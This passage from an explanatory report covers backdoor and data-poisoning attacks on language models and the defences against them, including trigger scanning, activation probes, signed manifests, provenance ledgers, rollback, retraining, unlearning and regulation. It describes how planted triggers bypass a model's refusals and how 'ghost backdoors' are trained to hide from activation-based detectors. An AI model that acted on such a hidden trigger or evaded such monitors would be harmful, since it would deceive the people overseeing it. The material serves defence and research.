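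This test was easier than a real audit. The list always contained the real trigger, and the team inserted each candidate where the trigger had been during training. A real auditor would have to try the whole vocabulary in several positions. Trigger phrases are much harder to find, because 24,000 tokens make 576 million possible pairs, each of which would need 150 test prompts, and nearly 14 trillion combinations of three.

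A high score also doesn't prove that a token is a planted trigger. In one model with 8 billion parameters, the typical random token produced harmful answers 53 percent of the time. Another model was trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, and 97 percent of random tokens made it label harmful messages safe, so the real trigger's top rank was not evidence that it had been planted. Hughes and colleagues consider such fragility suspicious, though ordinary weak safety training could also cause it.

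Planted triggers and jailbreaks can both make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse, but a planted trigger tends to bypass the normal refusal mechanism. The two can be told apart by measuring how strongly the model's parameters and the input together control its tendency to refuse. This measure tends to drop when the input contains a planted trigger. In one study, keeping only tokens that reduced it by at least a fifth removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones.

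Some backdoors have no trigger word to find. One of Hughes and colleagues' models wrote negative text whenever the conversation was about Elon Musk, and otherwise behaved normally. To find this backdoor, an auditor would already have to suspect that Musk was the target. A weak backdoor could also go unnoticed. When Hu and colleagues poisoned 2,500 documents in a training set of 100 billion tokens, the trigger worked on 1.4 percent of prompts in a single run. At that rate, a test with 150 prompts would produce about two successes, which an auditor could easily mistake for chance.

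### Looking inside the model

Some researchers look for backdoors in a model's activations instead of its answers. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and flags the prompt if the sum is high. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which such probes detected that a "sleeper agent" model was about to misbehave. The probes reportedly gave a randomly chosen prompt that would trigger misbehaviour a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99 percent of the time. Some of the probes had been trained only on generic pairs of contrasting statements, without any examples of the trigger.

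A probe of this kind can detect a trigger while the model is in use, but it cannot show in advance that the model is clean, because there is nothing to detect until the trigger appears. The score also doesn't translate directly into a false-alarm rate, which matters if only one prompt in a million contains a trigger. The models were laboratory examples, so a backdoor planted in another way might not leave the same sign. In the neuron-pruning paper, adding a trigger to a harmful request made its activations resemble those of a harmless one, so a monitor that looks for harmful requests would miss it.

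Most of these backdoors came from fine-tuning. Researchers can study backdoors planted in pretraining with Gaperon, a family of English-French models, because its developers deliberately included harmless triggers that switch the output to another language. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined the models' attention heads, small components that pass information between tokens. They compared the ten heads most important for processing the trigger with the ten most important for choosing the output language. Three to six heads were on both lists, depending on the model. An auditor who looks for a separate hidden mechanism may therefore find only parts that the model needs for ordinary work.

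*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found a different obstacle in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model. The signal from a nine-token Latin trigger travelled through the middle layers in directions that the model did not use to represent languages, so a search for signs of French in those layers would miss it. The two findings are compatible if the signal uses separate directions at first and reaches the normal language components later.

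*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines the same family with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. It suggests that these features can encode a rare trigger even when ordinary probes miss it. But the researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has thousands of features to examine and no obvious way to tell which one is dangerous.

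Attackers can also train a model to hide the signs. Hughes and colleagues planted what they call ghost backdoors by penalising any change in the model's activations or outputs on clean inputs. When the backdoor was meant to make a model's tone negative, the trigger worked about 68 percent of the time, excluding one model that the training had ruined. The method mostly failed for backdoors meant to make a model answer harmful requests, where the success rate fell from about 39 to 9 percent. The technique requires control of the training, so someone who only plants documents on the web could not use it.

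### Tests at the scale of current models

Developers run quality filters and duplicate removal on trillions of tokens, but not specifically to catch attackers. The best evidence for spectral signatures and partitioned training comes from collections of about 40,000 to 60,000 small images. Other methods examine a finished language model. Microsoft tested its scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Hughes and colleagues tested their method on models with up to 70 billion. Both ranges include many models that companies download and use.

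Neither test covers the leading commercial models, whose developers keep the parameters secret. Those developers could run the scanners themselves, but nobody has published how often the scanners miss a backdoor in models that large. Both teams planted their backdoors by fine-tuning. In Hughes and colleagues' models, 1 to 10 percent of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which may leave stronger traces than 250 documents scattered through pretraining and followed by months of clean text. Hughes and colleagues add that the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model recognising its situation, such as who is using it and for what. Their benchmark contains no triggers of this kind.

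## What protects the integrity of a training set?

Filters and scanners miss some poison, so developers also need measures that work even when nobody recognises it. Some expose unapproved changes to the data. Others limit how much one person can contribute, or let developers remove a bad source later.

### Hashes and signed lists of files

A hash is a short code computed from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code.

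When a developer approves a training set, a program computes the hash of every file and writes the results in a list called a manifest. Before each training run, the program computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest. If a file is missing, new or different, the run doesn't start.

An attacker who can change a file on a server can probably change the manifest on the same server, so the developer also signs the manifest. The developer uses a private key to produce a digital signature that is valid only for that manifest, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The attacker can still alter the file and its hash, but can't produce a valid signature for the altered manifest without the private key. The developer therefore has to keep the private key off the server.

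A valid signature proves that whoever holds the key approved exactly these files, but not that the files were sound. If the 40 planted rows were already in the clinic's table when a manager signed the manifest, the clinic will train on them every time it uses that table.

### Provenance records and synthetic labels

A provenance record shows where each example came from, who changed it and who approved it. *AI Data Security* (2025), the joint guidance from the NSA, CISA and others, recommends keeping these records in a signed ledger that people can add to but not alter. One way to do this is to include the hash of each entry in the next. If somebody rewrites entry 12, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 13. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later entry and every copy of the ledger that other people hold.

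The agencies also advise anyone who revises the data to sign the revision. If the database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the whole database. The agencies acknowledge that developers may sometimes have to delete old material, which they can't do in a ledger that nobody can alter. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping only hashes and notes in the ledger and storing the texts elsewhere. The developer can then delete a customer's conversation and still keep a record of the deletion.

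For synthetic examples, the record should include the generator and its version, the prompt, and any real example the generator worked from. The developer can then control the synthetic share of the training set and find all the output of a generator that later turns out to be faulty.

Synthetic text from the web rarely comes with such a record, though European law now requires some labelling. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), explains that providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date. Providers of older systems have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

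These marks will help developers recognise synthetic material from people who have no reason to hide it. Attackers can easily avoid or remove the marks, so a missing one proves little. Even a complete and genuine label may not be enough to show whether the content is true. The NSA guidance notes this limit for content credentials, which are signed metadata that record a picture's origin and later edits.

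### Limits on people, time and sources

A simple way to limit editing is to require a second person to approve any data that someone adds. A malicious employee then needs an accomplice or a careless reviewer. The training program can be given permission only to read the data, which is all it needs, so that an attacker who takes control of the program can't use it to rewrite the files.

A delay before accepting new web content gives moderators time to remove spam and undo vandalism. The developer should fetch the page again when the delay ends, because a copy saved on the first day would still contain any vandalism. Delays work only if somebody reviews the page in the meantime. The NSA and its partners concede that reviewers may miss subtle edits and that much of the open web has no reviewers.

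For crawled data, the agencies suggest checking that sources agree, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This makes an attack harder, though a large network such as Pravda could publish the same pair on all its sites. The agencies also advise organisations that can't do the necessary checks not to use web-crawled datasets until better safeguards exist. Developers of large language models could hardly follow that advice, because most of their pretraining text comes from the web.

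A cap on what each source may contribute works better as a fixed number of examples than as a percentage of the training set. A 1% cap lets one source contribute 200 examples to a set of 20,000, but 20,000 examples to a set of 2 million. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed for a simple backdoor hardly grows with the training set, so a percentage cap protects less as the set grows. Neither kind of cap helps if an attacker can pose as many separate sources.

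### A company's 20,000 conversations

Suppose a company with twelve employees sells appointment software to clinics. To build an assistant that answers customers' questions, it downloads an open language model and fine-tunes it on 20,000 support conversations. Of these, 14,000 are real ones from its inbox and 6,000 are synthetic. A larger model wrote 4,800 of the synthetic ones by varying existing conversations, and a contractor supplied the other 1,200.

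The company keeps a record of every conversation. Two of the records might look like this:

| | Real conversation | Synthetic conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Support inbox, customer account 212 | Name and version of the generator |
| Made from | Nothing earlier | Conversation 4417, using prompt 7 |
| Date | 3 March 2026 | 9 April 2026 |
| Changes | A program removed names and Ana checked the result | Ben corrected the name of a menu |
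| Approved by | Ben | Ana |
| Hash | Of the final text | Of the final text |

Before training, the company checks that the downloaded model's hash matches the one its developer published. It holds new conversations for 30 days so that it can exclude any from accounts that turn out to be fraudulent. It accepts at most 100 conversations from each customer, so planting 250 poisoned conversations would take three accounts. A cap of 20 would require 13 accounts but would discard most of what a large hospital sends.

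The cap on customers doesn't apply to the generator, which produced 24 percent of the training set. That is much more than any customer contributed, so a poisoned generator could do far more damage than a malicious customer. The company could split the work between two unrelated generators, which would make it less dependent on either one but double the number of suppliers it has to check.

Two employees also read 400 conversations chosen at random. If 1 percent of the whole set is bad, the chance that they see no bad conversations is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2 percent. If only 25 of the 20,000 are bad, the chance is about 60 percent, and that number was enough to bias Chaudhari and colleagues' teacher model. Reading a sample is therefore likely to catch widespread errors but can easily miss a small attack.

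After training, the company tests the new version on 500 reference conversations. Staff wrote the correct answers themselves, only two people can edit them, and the company never trains on them. The NSA guidance calls for such testing each time new data or user feedback goes into a model.

Suppose version 2 of the assistant handled 460 of the 500 conversations well and version 3 handled 455. A score like this typically varies by about six conversations either way by chance, so the difference may mean nothing. A small overall difference can also hide a serious fault. If 15 test conversations are about lost passwords and version 3 gets all of them wrong, its score falls by only 3 percentage points, so the company also compares results by topic. The test still won't reveal a backdoor unless one of the 500 conversations happens to contain the trigger.

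Finally, the company keeps the training data, the signed manifests, the training program with its settings, the downloaded model and every version it has released. Storing these is cheap. At 3,000 characters each, the conversations take up about 60 megabytes. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 16 gigabytes, so ten versions fit on an ordinary external drive.

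### Going back to an earlier version

In September, a customer reports that version 3 sends people who have lost their password to a web address the company doesn't own. A search finds the address in 30 of the contractor's 1,200 conversations, all of which the company first used for version 3.

The fastest response is to put version 2 back into service. It can't have learned from conversations that the company didn't have yet, and its hash shows whether anyone has altered it since. The company loses whatever version 3 did better, but customers stop seeing the false address the same day.

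Going back to an earlier version works only if the company knows when the poison arrived and has kept a version from before then. If the poison was already in the model the company downloaded, all the company's versions would be suspect. A developer without dated records might have to guess how far back to go.

### Retraining without the source

The next step is to train a new version without the poison. Deleting only the 30 known conversations would be risky, because the contractor's other conversations might contain poison nobody has noticed. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) warns that retraining fails if unidentified poison remains in the data, since the new model learns the trigger again.

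Provenance records let the company remove everything that came from the contractor without knowing which conversations are bad. It drops the contractor's 1,200 conversations and the 300 variations its own generator made from them, then trains again on the remaining 18,500. It starts from the downloaded model because version 3 retains what it learned from the poisoned conversations.

In an experiment reported in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025), retraining a language model on the same data without any of the poisoned examples lowered the attack's measured success rate from 90.29 to 22.56 percent. The paper counts this as full recovery, so the remaining 22.56 percent probably consists of answers that an unpoisoned model would also give. Retraining only one type of layer, which held about two thirds of the parameters, lowered the rate to 26.81 percent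 and so achieved about 94 percent of the improvement from retraining the whole model.

The company can retrain its model in hours or days, but retraining a model that was poisoned during pretraining could take months. This is the main reason to try removing the poison from the finished model instead.

### Making a model unlearn

Researchers call this machine unlearning. According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), the ideal result is a model equivalent to one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. A common method, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on the poisoned examples. An ordinary training step lowers the error on an example:

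new parameters = old parameters − step size × slope of the error

An unlearning step raises it:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × slope of the error

After enough steps, the model no longer favours the planted answers. But it uses the same parameters for other tasks, so too many steps can also make it worse at those tasks.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) report some of the better results in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, which studies models that summarise documents. They poisoned between 2.5 and 50 percent of the fine-tuning data without using a trigger, for example by pairing positive documents with negative summaries. They then looked for training examples with an unusually strong influence on the model, checked those for signs of manipulation, and applied gradient ascent to the suspicious ones to make the model unlearn them.

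On average, this restored 85.3 percent of the original behaviour using between a quarter and a sixth of the resources needed for full retraining, with almost no loss in the usual measure of summary quality. When the attacker adapted to the defence, for instance by making each poisoned example less influential, it restored 78 to 82 percent. Even after an 85 percent recovery, the company's assistant might still sometimes send customers to the false address.

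Unlearning a backdoor depends heavily on knowing the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) tested five backdoored models. After unlearning with triggers that the researchers had trained the models to describe, the backdoors worked at most 5.1 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 100 percent after unlearning with triggers from an automated search. Another unlearning method cut one model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 39.67 to 11.87 percent.

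Unlearning has unpredictable results even when the developer has identified the poisoned data. *MUBox* (2025) found that they varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved an image classifier's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled pictures, but not 5,000. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) found that none of the tested methods completely removed the effect of flipped labels.

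Newer methods cause less damage. Schoepf and Foster designed one for cases where the developer has found only some of the poison, and it reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 percent. But a company that can retrain in a few days has little reason to accept the uncertainty. The company can use version 2 while it trains a replacement, then test the replacement on the 500 reference conversations and a new set of questions about lost passwords.

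### Official guidance

The NSA and its partners wrote their guidance mainly for organisations that use AI in their operations, including defence contractors, US federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. These organisations are not obliged to follow it. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA only encourages them to review it.

The technical advice is specific about hashes, signatures and records, but much vaguer about whether the data is sound. The agencies call filtering out malicious data "a best-effort endeavor" and say prescribing exact methods is impractical. They suggest asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but the company's contractor could honestly certify this without having looked for any.

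Two other pieces of advice are weak protection against backdoors. The agencies recommend adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, but doing so barely weakened Souly and colleagues' backdoors. They also suggest that a gradual decline in a model's performance probably reflects changes in the world, while an abrupt one more likely indicates an attack. This may not help detect a well-made backdoor, which need not cause any decline.

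The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, which supplied many of the definitions in the first section, gives developers and security staff shared names for attacks, including poisoning, and describes ways to reduce the harm. NIST calls it voluntary guidance, so developers can choose which defences to adopt based on their own assessment of the risks.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties on training data apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. For these systems, Article 10 requires suitable practices for managing training, validation and test data. The practices must cover the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, the assumptions behind it, and any gaps or biases that could cause harm. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The European Commission's *Article 10* page reproduces this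 text alongside a summary that says only "free of errors", but the summary has no legal force.

Article 10 doesn't mention poisoning or require hashes, and its quality standards apply to real and synthetic data alike. But RGPD's *Article 10 Data and data governance* explains that a developer may use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough.

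Article 15(5), which mentions poisoning by name, requires high-risk systems to include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components, such as a model that the developer downloaded (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article does not specify a method, an acceptable poison rate or a testing schedule. In a commentary on AI contracts, Lewis Silkin notes that the measures must be appropriate to the risks and circumstances, so a developer has to decide what is enough and be ready to defend that decision.

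These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, postponing them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight as reasons. Those standards should eventually make "appropriate" more concrete.

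The appointment company's assistant probably isn't high-risk. According to the National Law Review, the listed high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The company may still have to mark the assistant's output as machine-generated. The clinic's diabetes model is more likely to be covered, because medical devices are among the products with the 2028 date.

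Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private clinic's diagnostic model that goes on sale in 2027 could therefore remain exempt from Articles 10 and 15 for years, although medical device rules would still apply to it.
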